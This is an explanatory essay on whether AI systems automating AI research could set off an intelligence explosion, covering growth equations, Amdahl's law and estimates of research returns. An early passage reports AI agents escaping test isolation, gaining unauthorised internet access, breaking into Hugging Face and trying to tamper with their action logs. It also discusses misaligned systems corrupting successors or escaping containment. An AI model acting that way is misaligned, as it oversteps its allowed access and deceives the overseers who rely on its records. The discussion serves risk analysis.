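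Favaro and Clark describe a risk that could grow if models build their successors. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, and such faults could become more frequent and less well understood with each generation, until people lose control. This could happen without any system planning a deception and without a sudden jump in ability. Alignment could also improve with each generation, if well-aligned models find solutions that people have missed. Favaro and Clark say they are least certain about this part.

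They are more confident that the rest of the world would lag behind the laboratory. Even with better AI, finding out what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, and scheduled elections would not come any sooner. They conclude that the world should have the option of slowing AI development. Anthropic has a commercial interest in persuading people that its models are powerful, which is a good reason to look for other evidence of how far automation has gone.

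### Twenty-two authors and three risks

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presented a version of the classical argument in September 2026. Chan and Winter's coauthors include some of the best-known people in AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, as well as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic.

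The 22 authors' agreement does not amount to 22 independent confirmations, partly because Davidson and Eth are among them, and Aschenbrenner had already cited Davidson's work in support of his own forecast. Chan and colleagues also base part of their account of the risks on the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment with Bengio as its first author. They cite it for the claims that nobody yet knows how to reliably use AI systems to oversee other AI systems and that a loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

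The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and argues that software improvements alone could cause one. It says that the existing evidence is consistent with this, and that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough but are probably getting close. One calculation assumes that AI has taken over all AI research, that recent estimates of its productivity hold, and that no other bottleneck appears. Under these assumptions, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

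Chan and colleagues present their claim as measurable, whereas Good gave no way to tell whether an intelligence explosion was approaching. They want governments to obtain figures from AI companies, including the share of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithmic efficiency is improving.

They also estimate the size of the automated workforce from existing compute. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on a test of AI research skill that allows up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million falls inside that range, although he assumed that eight hours of thinking takes only about a tenth as many tokens. Both estimates assume that the systems are as good as expert researchers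 and cost no more to run than today's models.

The paper describes three risks from the acceleration. One is that AI's abilities would grow faster than society could adapt. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders might speed up at the same pace. In biology, AI could help to design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. The paper also gives reasons why society might have more time to adapt. AI could surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it did so in general, and new technologies would still need experiments, materials and permits.

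Another risk is a loss of oversight. As people do less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and would gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could then corrupt its successors or escape the computers meant to contain it. As an example of escape, Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident is evidence that agents can get past containment, but not that they would sabotage a successor. Faster AI research could also speed up safety work.

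The remaining risk is that checks on power erode. The authors argue that states, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the others. An intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first. Within a country, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power. This is close to the classical premise of a decisive strategic advantage (premise 3), except that the winner could be a group of people whose AI systems fully obey them. A lead would matter less if the leader's advances spread quickly to its rivals, or if the new abilities helped defenders more than attackers.

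## How would AI systems that do AI research speed up AI progress?

AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress through a feedback loop. Their research produces better software, which lets the same hardware run more or better AI researchers, and these improve the software again. Chan and colleagues rely on this loop when they calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

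*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including the structure of a neural network, the training method, the training data and the scaffolding, which is the code around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in stages. Better software can make AI cheaper or more capable. GPT-3.5 Turbo did roughly what GPT-3.5 had done with less compute, while GPT-4 could do things that GPT-3.5 could not. These improvements would give an automated laboratory more AI researchers or better ones.

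Other technologies have loops of this kind. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. But people still do much of the design work, so better software speeds up only part of it. Chan and colleagues think AI research could be different because AI systems may come to do nearly all of it, and each improvement would then strengthen nearly the whole workforce.

### Why software closes the loop faster than chips

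A company can start using a better algorithm almost immediately, while better chips usually take years to reach a data centre. Software has also improved faster than hardware. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, whereas the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

Some software loops are much faster than others. According to Ord (2026) in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an AI system could redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, a better method for the main stage of training takes months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. Ord expects the very fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside the scaffolding stays the same. A software intelligence explosion would therefore have to rely at least partly on training new models,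 which is slower.

Eth and Davidson, like Kokotajlo and Lifland, assume that the amount of hardware stays fixed. Companies would probably keep buying chips, though, which would speed up progress further.

### How many researchers could the hardware run?

Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model has enough hardware to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands in early 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years.

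Chan and colleagues get their figure of 20 million researchers by dividing OpenAI's daily capacity by the output they treat as one day's work by a human researcher. That output is a model's average in runs of up to eight hours on a test of AI research skill.

10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

If a researcher's day takes 5 × 10^4 tokens, the estimate rises to 2 × 10^8, and if it takes 5 × 10^6, the estimate falls to 2 × 10^6. The range is wide because nobody knows how many tokens are equivalent to a day of human work. A model that works for eight hours may achieve much less or much more than a good researcher does in a day.

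The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It put OpenAI's capacity at about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted that into workers in two ways. The first assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so OpenAI could match 80 million people. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 typically needed for a software task that takes a person an hour, which was between 100,000 and a million. At that rate, the same capacity matches only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and it applied only to tasks that AI could already do.

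Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. This could easily be wrong at first, because recent models do better when they use more compute on each problem. If expert-level work took a thousand times as many tokens, the company could run only 20,000 AI researchers instead of 20 million. That is still about twice as many people as worked at the leading AI companies in 2025, by Epoch AI's rough count, but the company would have to take all of this capacity away from its customers. Eth and Davidson reply that the cost would soon fall. If efficiency doubled every six months, a thousandfold reduction would take five years, though they expect AI to have shortened the doubling time by then.

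A huge increase in research labour would produce a smaller increase in the speed of research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Their median estimate is that software progress would become only eight times as fast, partly because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and partly because the compute for experiments stays the same. Their range is 2 to 32 times.

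### The growth equation

The effect described so far is a one-time increase in speed. Progress will keep getting faster after that only if the workforce grows quickly enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues compare these two effects using an equation from the economics of innovation, based on a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

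dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of the software.
- t is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves.
- E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how good and how fast they are.
- λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to add researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 41% faster.
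- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed workforce improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of quality takes that workforce twice as long as the one before.

Jones was describing a whole economy, where the supply of researchers depends on the human population. With β above 0, a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower percentage progress, so their number must grow to keep the rate steady. AI could remove the population limit because better software would add to the research workforce.

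Suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures how efficiently the systems run. When A doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much compute, so the same hardware can run twice as many. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (kA)^λ = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, or the speed of improvement relative to the current level:

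(dA/dt) / A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A also doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But each doubling uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

One can also estimate r from the period when people did the research. If software improved at a steady rate during that time, growth in the number of researchers must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of the work. In the equation, λ times the growth rate of labour then equals β times the growth rate of software, so software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of labour. This is why Eth and Davidson can define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Applying the result to AI researchers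 requires assuming that adding them has the same effect as adding people.

### Fading, steady and accelerating progress

Eth and Davidson illustrate the possible outcomes with a toy model in which all progress comes from writing papers. The hardware initially runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers. Further doublings allow it to run four, then eight. The outcome depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

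| Outcome | r | Papers needed for the first four doublings | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 0.63 | 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 |
| Steady | 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Accelerating | 1.71 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. Progress still accelerates in the last row because each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the previous doubling, while the workforce doubles.

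*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that full automation can lead to any of the three outcomes, so it does not guarantee Good's intelligence explosion. The equation gives the condition for an explosion, which was missing from Good's argument.

Progress could still be fast even as it slowed. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would improve about thirtyfold within a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the current rate of improvement from software and hardware combined. The improvement would come, though, when AI could already do everything human AI researchers can.

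None of these outcomes involves a jump in capability, so the loop is compatible with Christiano's view that a slightly worse system comes before each powerful one. Each new system would arrive sooner after the last.

### Ten times as fast after 17 months

Chan and colleagues take λ and β for their numerical example from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Averaging the central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The returns to research effort are then about 1.4, but the uncertainty range includes values below 1.

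The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. The first nine doublings then take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months, or about 17 months in total. The growth rate passes ten times its starting value during the ninth doubling, at which point a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. By the end of that doubling, the software is 512 times as good and the growth rate is about eleven times its starting value.

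The starting point is cautious in one respect, because it assumes the automated workforce has no advantage over today's researchers on the first day. If full automation immediately made software progress eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, the same nine doublings would take only about two months.

The value of λ is much less cautious. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Economists normally expect λ to be 1 or less because researchers get in one another's way, and Davidson and Houlden's median assumption is 0.6. A lower λ slows the acceleration because the pace depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, β is about 0.43 and each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. Progress then takes about three years to become ten times as fast, and the software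 has to improve about a millionfold first, compared with a few hundredfold when λ is 1.40. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore evidence that progress would accelerate, but it isn't enough to predict how soon the acceleration would become dramatic.

### From efficiency to researchers

Research labour is the only input in the equation that can limit progress. Chan and colleagues leave out compute for experiments and data for training, and a shortage of either could slow the loop. They also assume that AI can do every research task, so the equation does not describe the period when people still do some of them.

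The step from better software to more research labour is also doubtful. Setting E = kA makes sense if A measures the compute needed to run a model, since halving that compute allows twice as many copies. But most available estimates of r use the compute needed to train a model. Reducing training compute lets a company build a more capable system with the same hardware, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the two rise in proportion, which they concede is questionable.

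Cunningham and colleagues avoid this assumption by splitting the step into two links. Better algorithms raise a model's capabilities, and better capabilities raise the amount of useful research it can do. The strength of the loop is r multiplied by the strength of each link. Suppose r is 1.4. If a 1% gain in efficiency leads to 1% more effective research labour, the loop has a strength of 1.4 and progress accelerates. If the same gain leads to only 0.6% more labour, the strength is 0.84 and progress fades.

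The link could also be stronger than Chan and colleagues assume. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to do what one brilliant researcher can, so a gain in ability might be worth more than a proportional gain in numbers. Davidson and Houlden guess that doubling the efficiency of training is worth about as much as quadrupling the number of copies. They base this on small machine-learning experiments and on studies of how much people differ in productivity, neither of which closely resembles AI systems doing AI research.

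Ord says that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the growth is in the amount of work that AI can do. Ho and Whitfill write that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. The classical argument depends on AI becoming broadly superhuman (premise 2), and a larger AI workforce would bring that about only if it discovered how to build more capable systems.

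Automated AI research might find ways to improve AI's abilities in some fields and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow abilities. An AI can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, but it may have no quick way to check whether a business strategy or a medical treatment works. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time while other abilities improved much more slowly.

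### Infinite progress in finite time

If r stays above 1, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is impossible. In the 17-month example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so an infinite number would take only about 19 months. Nobody in this debate appears to expect that. Ho and Whitfill note that Jones's model was made for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and that it sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, they would have to wait for experiments to finish and make some discoveries in sequence.

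Ord traces the problem to the assumption that improvement is continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, because a system has to find a better method and start using it before the next round can benefit. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so progress stays finite however much each round achieves.

Ord illustrates the infinite case with a model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month. After five doublings, just under four years in, the next one would take three weeks by the original rule but has to take a month. From then on, speed would double once a month, which is extraordinarily fast, but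 the doublings would no longer get shorter.

There is presumably also a limit to how good software can become on a fixed stock of hardware. Davidson and Houlden model this limit by reducing r a little with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress accelerates while r is above 1, then slows and stops. They place the ceiling between a million and ten million billion times the efficiency of the first systems that can fully automate AI research, and they admit that this range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

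Under these assumptions, they estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. They do not expect 30 years of progress in that time without a radically new approach to AI. A year of progress here means a year's progress at the recent pace, including gains from additional compute.

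## How can smooth progress become abrupt when the last research tasks are automated?

Chan and colleagues begin their 17-month calculation when AI has taken over all AI research. Until then, people still do part of the work, and research can go no faster than their part allows. AI could therefore improve steadily for years while speeding up research only modestly, then speed it up greatly as the last human tasks are automated.

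### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers faced the same problem in the 1960s, when they wanted to know how much faster a program would run if they sped up only part of it. They call the answer Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl.

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

For AI research, f is the share of the work that AI does, measured by the time people would need for it, and k is how many times faster AI does that share. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI works 1,000 times as fast as they do. If AI does half the project, the human half still takes 50 days, so the speed-up is only about 2. At 90%, 10 days of human work remain and the speed-up is about 10. At 99%, one day of human work remains, AI needs a tenth of a day for the rest, and the speed-up is about 91. When AI does everything, the project takes a tenth of a day and the speed-up is 1,000, so automating the last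 1% of the work multiplies the speed of research by about 11.

Now suppose AI takes over another tenth of the work every year. Research runs at twice its old speed after five years, five times after eight, and ten times after nine. During the tenth year, it speeds up from ten times the old speed to a thousand times. The first nine years produce about 23 years of progress at the old pace, and the tenth produces about 46.

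AI takes on no more additional work in the tenth year than in the first, and the speed of research rises continuously. But in the last five weeks, research goes from 91 times its original speed to 1,000 times. The final speedup could be even more abrupt, because faster research would probably also speed up the automation of the remaining tasks.

This sharp rise at the end depends on a large k. If AI did its share only eight times as fast as people (k = 8), the speed-up would be 4.7 with 90% of tasks automated, 7.5 with 99% and 8 with all of them, so automating the last tasks would add little. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for the speed-up from full automation is also eight.

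Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a further reason to doubt very large values. Extra researchers help only to the extent that the research can be divided into useful tasks, carried out at the same time and combined. Like Ho and Whitfill, the article objects that the usual growth models include no such limit, but it still says automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

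### When one task can make up for another

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, production requires many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. The automated tasks become cheap and plentiful, so the tasks that people still do account for a growing share of the cost and increasingly determine how fast the economy grows. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Playing a string quartet, for example, takes as many people and as much time as it did two centuries ago, so concerts have become expensive compared with factory goods.

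Full automation would remove this limit. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, explains why many standard growth models then predict ever faster growth. An economy could use its output to build more AI workers, which would produce more output.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones to AI research itself. The number of people and the amount of hardware stay fixed, while better software improves two things. One is capability, which here means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The other is efficiency, the amount of research work that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. As long as people are fully occupied with the tasks AI cannot do, research output is

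R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do.
- L is the number of human researchers.
- X is the amount of work the AI systems can supply, expressed as a number of researchers.
- σ (sigma) measures how far doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another. It lies between 0 and 1.

For example, a company that is slow at choosing good experiments might compensate by running more mediocre ones. If σ is 0, no such compensation is possible, and the formula gives almost the same results as Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 gives very different results. The table assumes that AI can supply 1,000 times as much work as the human researchers.

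| Share of tasks AI can do | Speed-up by Amdahl's law | Research output by Tadepalli's formula, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 207 |
| 99% | 91 | 959 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,001 |

Amdahl's law implies that most of the gain comes from automating the last 1% of tasks, but in Tadepalli's formula that step adds only about 4%, because AI has already compensated for most of the work that people do slowly. The acceleration would still be large, but it would start earlier and take longer.

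Nobody has a good measurement of σ for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of how automation affects the whole economy and also tests values from 0 to 0.83. The right value may be low for some tasks. For instance, if researchers are optimising the wrong measure of success, more experiments will not make up for failing to notice the mistake.

The last tasks also matter less if hardware is scarce. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough hardware to run AI that does the work of 900 more. People and AI together can do at most 1,000 researchers' work, and they reach that limit once AI can do 90% of the tasks. Automating the last 10% then adds nothing until the AI systems become more efficient. By contrast, a company with 2,000 researchers and the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues estimated would keep gaining from automation until AI could do 99.99%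 of the tasks.

### Can automation outrun the remaining human tasks?

The discussion so far has held the number of human tasks fixed, but it shrinks as AI improves. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it could shrink quickly enough to make growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In its model of a whole economy, better AI speeds up research in several fields, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

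In the simplest version, automating only 13% of tasks in every sector is enough. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the authors' summary, explains that this surprisingly low figure depends on ignoring bottlenecks. A 1% increase in the number of AI workers is assumed to always add the same percentage to output, however many there are and however few people work alongside them. A simulation that makes the same simplification reaches infinite growth within six years, given full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere. Even without bottlenecks, an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to reach infinite growth.

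With bottlenecks, each addition to a large AI workforce contributes less than the one before, because the work only people can do slows everything else. This effect, which Davidson and colleagues call "endogenous dampening", would make growth fade if nothing else changed. But each newly automated task gives the AI workforce more to do, and they show that growth can remain explosive if automation advances fast enough.

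Tadepalli works out how fast is fast enough for AI research. Progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware if two conditions hold:

- Each doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubles the efficiency of the AI systems. This is the earlier condition on r, applied to the compute needed to run a model instead of the compute needed to train one.
- Each doubling of cumulative research effort also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by enough. With σ at 0.61, it has to shrink by about 24%. With σ at 0, it has to halve.

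If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans eventually hold back research. If only capability improves, the same amount of computing work is spread over more tasks. When both improve, progress accelerates even though, in the model, AI never does every task. A software intelligence explosion can therefore start before full automation, without a last task whose automation sets it off.

To estimate how quickly the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If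 people still did 10% of the work, they would do 4% after one doubling, 1.6% after two and 0.6% after three.

At that pace, the human share would fall from 10% to 1% in about eleven months and from 1% to 0.1% in another eleven. By Amdahl's law with k at 1,000, research would go from 10 times its original speed to 91 times, and then to 500. This is very fast, but far more gradual than the earlier example, in which the last 1% was automated in five weeks. How abrupt the end looks therefore depends partly on whether automation continues at a steady rate or slows as fewer tasks remain.

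Over half of the growth in time horizons comes from more training compute, which a software intelligence explosion could not rely on. After removing that contribution, Tadepalli still estimates that each doubling of research effort cuts the human-only share by about 60%. That comfortably meets the condition at either value of σ.

The efficiency condition is much closer to its threshold. AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that vary all the uncertain inputs, both conditions hold 49% of the time. Only the efficiency condition fails in 37% of cases, and only the capability condition fails in 7%. Tadepalli warns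 against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates.

These results suggest that the remaining human tasks may be a smaller obstacle than the cost of running AI researchers. But the estimate for capability assumes that only a task's length makes it difficult for AI. Deciding which line of research to abandon might take an experienced scientist an hour and still be beyond a system that can complete week-long programming tasks. If a few such short tasks cannot be automated, the human share will stop shrinking, and the result of Aghion, Jones and Jones will apply after all.

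### Three years from partial to full automation

Partial automation already has large effects in Tom Davidson's 2023 model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute rises, AI can do more of the tasks in the economy and more of the research into software and hardware. This also attracts investment, which buys more chips. The additional research and chips raise effective compute further.

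Davidson's central estimate is about three years between AI that could do 20% of all work, by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. Systems far better than people would follow within another year. These figures describe what AI would be able to do, and businesses might take much longer to use it. The estimate also depends heavily on how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20% automation. Davidson thought it might need anywhere from ten times to a billion times as much, most likely around 10,000 times.

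Davidson's setting for bottlenecks corresponds to a σ of about 0.67, close to Tadepalli's 0.61. AI can therefore speed up research considerably while people still do some of it. The model can stop producing an explosion if tasks become much poorer substitutes for one another, or if adding researchers helps much less. Some of the model's dates already look wrong. For example, Davidson guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034, roughly a decade later than they did. This is a reason to be cautious about the three-year figure too, although it doesn't show whether that figure is too high or too low.

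In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson expected AI to make researchers about five times as productive, and soon afterwards to be able to do all the work at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. He pointed out that people can do most of this work on a laptop. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up means that AI does about 80% of the work, so his forecast requires AI to take over the remaining 20% quickly. On this forecast, people would notice the acceleration before full automation, which is how Christiano also expected a takeoff to begin.

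### Growth spurts

AI may also speed up research for a while and then run into a different bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes "growth spurts". They expect AI to be better at improving the aspects of an AI system where it can check the results more easily, such as running speed rather than architecture.

Suppose that running a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the second process's compute reduces the total from 100 units to 75, a saving of 25%. The next two halvings reduce it to 62.5 and then 56.25, savings of 17% and 10%. The total can never fall below 50 units, however good the second process becomes. This is Amdahl's law again, this time applied to the software that the research produces.

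Other spurts end because a component has little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half the chip's potential speed, it can become at most twice as fast. During either kind of spurt, progress may meet the mathematical condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so a few months of rapid gains would be weak evidence that the loop can continue.

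Progress that has stalled can also restart abruptly. In the example, the first process still takes 50 units and the second now takes about 6. If AI learns to improve the first process too, halving it cuts the total by 44%. Progress might therefore alternate between bursts and pauses, even if AI's ability to do research improves smoothly.

### How abrupt the threshold would be

Crossing the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration need not look dramatic. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the self-improvement loop with a reproduction number, which measures how far the effect of a small improvement carries over from one development cycle to the next. It works like the neutron count in Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy. The number is larger when better AI helps research more and when more of that benefit survives testing, review and the training of the next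 system, and smaller when further progress gets harder more quickly.

If the reproduction number rises gradually from 0.99 to 1.01, the effects change from fading very slowly to growing very slowly, so nobody looking at the pace of progress would notice much at first. Adding people and compute to research would speed up progress without moving the number across 1, so rapid progress does not show that the threshold has been passed. Improvements also spread between companies, and Burtsev shows that the industry as a whole can be above the threshold while every company on its own is below it.

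The length of a development cycle limits how sharp the acceleration can be, as in Ord's account of improvement in rounds. Amdahl's law does not include this delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a cycle of six months, the effect of an improvement grows at most 1.5-fold every six months, however much research AI does in between.

The change could be more abrupt if people keep doing tasks that AI can already do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI's ability to do the research from a company's decision to let it, since regulation or slow adoption might keep people doing the work. Suppose a company requires human approval for steps that make up a tenth of the work. By Amdahl's law with k at 1,000, dropping the requirement would raise research speed from 10 times to 1,000 times once the new arrangements were working, with no change in AI's ability. Christiano thought this kind of delayed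 adoption could lead to a hard takeoff.

Automating the last research tasks can make progress "sudden" in one of the three senses, a sharp rise in its rate. It does not by itself produce a jump in level, because each system still follows slightly weaker ones. A jump would occur if a company saved up months of accelerated research for a single training run. For a short takeoff, the faster progress would have to last until superintelligence, which depends on whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

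The most abrupt version also requires AI to work hundreds of times as fast as people, and enough hardware to run far more AI researchers than there are human researchers. The remaining human tasks would have to be nearly impossible to work around, and they would have to be automated at a steady or rising rate rather than more and more slowly. If more work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others, as Tadepalli and Davidson assume, much of the acceleration would come while people were still doing some of the research.

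## Do new ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows?

Progress often takes more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development had needed substantially more research labour to keep improving at the same rate. Chan and colleagues put this growing need for research first among the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion.

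Ideas getting harder to find would not by itself prevent a rapid takeoff, because the automated workforce would grow too. Improving computer hardware has required ever more research, yet Eth and Davidson report that each doubling of cumulative research spending has historically halved the cost of computing about seven times, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They call this number the returns to research effort, r, and think their estimates may be too high, since some of the savings came from larger factories and more experienced workers. Even so, ideas can clearly become harder to find while r stays above 1, the threshold above which fully automated research would accelerate.

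### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson cite a study of many kinds of algorithms, in which the typical kind became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year over several decades. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson put little weight on this result, partly because it is unclear whether these are the right people to count.

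Bloom and his co-authors had the same problem. They wanted to include the falling price of light, which is well documented, but the savings came from research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things. They could not work out which research to count, so they left lighting out.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for AI and related software more carefully, by starting with a wide range of plausible values and using data to narrow it, though the data often don't narrow it much. Erdil and colleagues warn that, in many cases, no measure of research effort explains the record of progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Researchers surely do make a difference, so the measures are probably poor.

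Eth and Davidson's central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. They gave this figure the most weight because computer vision relies on the same kind of neural networks as today's leading AI systems. Their central estimates in four other areas were 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 0.8 for chess.

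Chess programs have ratings that go back many years, whereas most areas of AI have only an average rate of improvement, so the chess figure, an r below 1, rests on better data. Eth and Davidson discount it because, they say, the programs did not depend on deep neural networks. That is not entirely true of Stockfish, the program that Erdil and colleagues tracked from 2013 to 2024, since its efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks.

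In March 2025, Eth and Davidson adjusted these estimates for omitted factors and got a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. They gave a 30% to 60% chance that such an explosion would follow full automation if hardware stayed fixed and people did not prevent it.

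Later that year, Ho and Whitfill published estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of papers in each field to measure research effort. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold of 1. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, so progress in those fields might fade even under full automation. All three intervals assume that the growth equation is correct and that papers are a fair measure of research effort.

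### Are the estimates too high or too low?

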